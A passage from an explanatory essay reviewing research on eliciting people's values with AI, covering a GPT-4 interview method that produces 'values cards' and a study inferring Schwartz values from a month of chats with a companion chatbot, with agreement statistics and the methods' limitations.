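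Klingefjord and colleagues also looked at whether relevant experience counted for more. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". It rose towards the top of the PageRank results as more judgements came in, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it concerns one card on one topic, and the card came up in only about 13 of 60 conversations (22%).

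They also take it as a good sign that participants approved cards from other prompts about as often as cards from their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time), because this could mean the cards apply beyond the situations that produced them. But the rates could also be similar if the cards were all rather general and agreeable.

### What the interviewer leaves out

The interviews don't use a fixed list, but GPT-4 affects the result at nearly every stage. It asks the questions, writes the cards, suggests which values are related and writes the stories. The researchers prompted it to make each change of values sound like a plausible gain in wisdom, so it isn't surprising that many participants agreed. Showing some participants the same change in reverse would be a useful check. If they also found the reversed story convincing, the arrow between the two values would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more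 than the participants' values.

The method also leaves out some things that many people would call values. If someone begins with "Abortion is murder", the chatbot treats it as a slogan and looks for something more personal behind it. The resulting card might be about helping the girl find people with more life experience. The person may hold that value, but the card doesn't mention the life of the fetus, which is probably what they care about most here. Participants who began with slogans were as likely as others to say the process captured what they cared about, which is some evidence against this worry.

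Removing such statements probably also helps explain why the graph had so little conflict. The researchers left out pairs of values they couldn't reconcile, which happened about 4% of the time. They concede that the method can't resolve disputes in which one side has to lose, and suggest voting or separate models for different groups.

It is also unclear how many values the interviews missed. The researchers could estimate this by counting how many of the 85 cards came from just one or two people, much as ecologists use counts of rarely seen species to estimate how many they haven't seen. Even a good estimate would cover only what Americans say about these three prompts, and someone who cares deeply about a river, for example, has little reason to mention it while discussing homework.

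The process is also slow. A typical participant took 15 minutes to produce one card and a few judgements. Someone comparing responses could make many choices in that time, though each would reveal less about her reasons.

### Inferring values from a month of chats

An AI system might not need to ask people about their values if it could infer them from ordinary conversation. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, tested this with 20 people in their twenties, whom they recruited mostly through their own networks. Over about a month, the participants sent an average of 159 messages to a friendly AI companion called Day, about work, friends, games and whatever else came up. Day's instructions didn't mention values.

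A language model then read each person's chats and tried to answer Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire as that person would. On a scale from 1 to 6, its answers matched the person's exactly 30% of the time and were within one point 64% of the time. Two people answering at random would match exactly 17% of the time and be within one point 44% of the time. The model did better than chance overall, but agreement varied widely between values. The last column of the table gives a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

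| Value | Within one point | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Self-direction in thought | 75% | 0.01 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Security of society | 54% | 0.08 |

The model's ratings of self-direction in thought were usually close, but they were almost no help in identifying who valued it more. This is probably because most of these young people rated it highly, so a model could get close by guessing a high number for everyone. With only 20 participants, all of these figures are uncertain.

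In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants thought that a chart of their own survey answers represented them better than a chart of the model's answers. Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one had misread some of the survey questions. Another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, and that she would answer more boldly next time.

The chats were open-ended, but the researchers scored them on a fixed list, Schwartz's 19 values. They chose Schwartz's questionnaire partly to compare the model's answers with people's own, and they suggest that others could let users define the values themselves.

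Another part of the study avoided the list. The model answered questions in each participant's voice, based either on the chats or on that person's 19 survey scores. Some were questions that participants themselves would ask a potential friend, such as what love means to them. Participants rated how much each answer sounded like them, from 1 to 6. On these personal questions, the answers based on chats averaged 4.83 and those based on survey scores averaged 4.62. Using the chats therefore improved the ratings only slightly, and part of that improvement may come from the model copying how participants write. Several participants said an answer could express their beliefs in words they would never use.

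The model's most revealing mistakes were about things people hadn't mentioned. One man rated the security of his country at 5, but the model gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. Another rated caring for nature at 6, and the model also gave that a 2. A system that assumes people don't care about what they don't mention will miss many of the values they take for granted.

People may also believe the system when it is wrong. The man who had rated security at 5 decided that the model was right after reading its explanation that he didn't really think about security. He may have learned something about himself, or a fluent explanation may have led him to dismiss something he values. Yun and colleagues recommend showing users the messages behind each conclusion, along with reasons to doubt it. Users also need some protection from the companies that hold these profiles, a concern for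 17 of the 20 participants.

A chatbot could avoid some of these mistakes by asking about whatever hasn't come up. It would need a way to notice what was missing, and a list such as Schwartz's could supply topics, as long as users could also bring up values of their own.
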